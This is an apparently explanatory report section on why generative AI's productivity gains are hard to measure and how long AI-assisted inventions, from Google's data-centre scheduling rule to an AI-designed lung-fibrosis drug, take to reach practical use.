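Workers probably didn't turn all the time they saved into output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that Korean users of generative AI saved 3.8 per cent of their time, but used it to lighten their workload instead of producing more. Executives report even smaller effects. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 89 per cent said that AI had not affected their productivity over the past three years. On average,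 executives thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29 per cent over that period, or about 0.1 per cent a year.

AI's contribution so far is therefore probably between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points a year. Even 0.6 points would be hard to see in figures that the government revises by almost as much. The effect will grow if the executives are right that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

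Data on jobs are no more decisive. Esposito and Zhang find that payrolls up to early 2026 changed no differently in industries more exposed to language models. In their model, a sudden large improvement in AI would have cut paid hours by about 4.6 per cent, which the data rule out. The same improvement spread over seven years would cut hours by at most 0.2 per cent before they recovered. That is too small to detect, so payroll data cannot distinguish a gradual effect from none. Goldman Sachs's forecast of significant gains around 2030 also remains untested.

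### Inventions that can go straight into use

Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI also makes research more efficient. Much of this evidence consists of AI-related patents and companies that mention AI in connection with research (about 60 companies a quarter since 2023). Neither shows that something invented with AI has reached a user. Individual inventions are more informative, although AI companies chose which ones to publicise.

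In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and revise programs, tests each version automatically, and builds on the versions that score best. One of its programs was a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. By the time of the announcement, Google had been using the rule for more than a year and said the rule was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google could test the rule in simulations based on past workloads, and could use it without new equipment or anyone else's agreement.

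AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips. Google could use another of AlphaEvolve's inventions as soon as it passed the tests, but the circuit change had to wait for a future generation of chips because circuits are fixed once a chip is made.

Even software usually has to go through more people than Google's scheduling rule did before it is used. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

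The speed-up formula implies that coding made up about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release if coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. This is only an illustration, because developers may also have written more code for each release, or code that they later threw away, in which case coding's share was larger. The downloads suggest that limited demand for new software is a further constraint.

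### Inventions that wait for checking, testing or building

Using a new mathematical result doesn't require a factory, but people have to be able to trust its proof before they build on it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. For those, mathematicians need to confirm only that the formal theorem matches the intended one. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, so those will need much more human checking. Even a correct theorem may have no practical use for decades, or ever.

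Inventions in chemistry and biology also require physical work. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were the most likely to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. Researchers in Berkeley reported the same month that their robotic laboratory had made dozens of predicted compounds in 17 days, but other chemists disputed whether any were really new. Faster synthesis helped, but people still had to check what the robots had made. Turning a stable crystal into a product takes much more work, because a company has to find a property worth paying for and a cheap way to make the material.

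The starting date for such discoveries can be hard to determine. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, measuring the lag from Anthropic's announcement would leave out years of earlier work. Putting the enzymes to any practical use would still take further development, which might include the kind of scale-up that penicillin needed.

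Drugs wait longest for testing. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. Its researchers had a candidate drug after about 18 months. In June 2025, more than four years later, they published the results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Lung capacity improved slightly in patients on the highest dose, but the trial mainly tested safety and was too small to show that the drug works. By then, preparation and testing had taken almost three times as long as the design, and larger trials were still to come.

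### Why short lags are the first to appear

These cases fit the division of delays in the previous section. Inventions reached use quickly when they could be evaluated automatically and the inventor could also use them. The others had to wait for people, experiments or equipment, much as earlier inventions did. A handful of publicised examples cannot show how common each kind is.

Any early average of these lags will also be too short. Suppose AI helps produce 300 inventions in 2023, of which 100 take two years to have an effect, 100 take ten years and 100 take forty. By the end of 2026, only the first 100 have had an effect, so the measured average lag is two years. The true average is more than 17 years, but nobody can calculate it until 2063. The same problem made the adoption of recent technologies look faster in the international data.

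Google's scheduling rule did not wait decades, so long waits are not inevitable for every invention, but we cannot conclude from the data that they have ended. A fairer test would follow all the inventions of a given year, including the failures, and compare those made with AI with similar ones made without it. If most drugs take a little over ten years to reach the market, as new antibiotics often do, a comparison of drugs whose design finished in 2021 could give a useful answer in the early 2030s.
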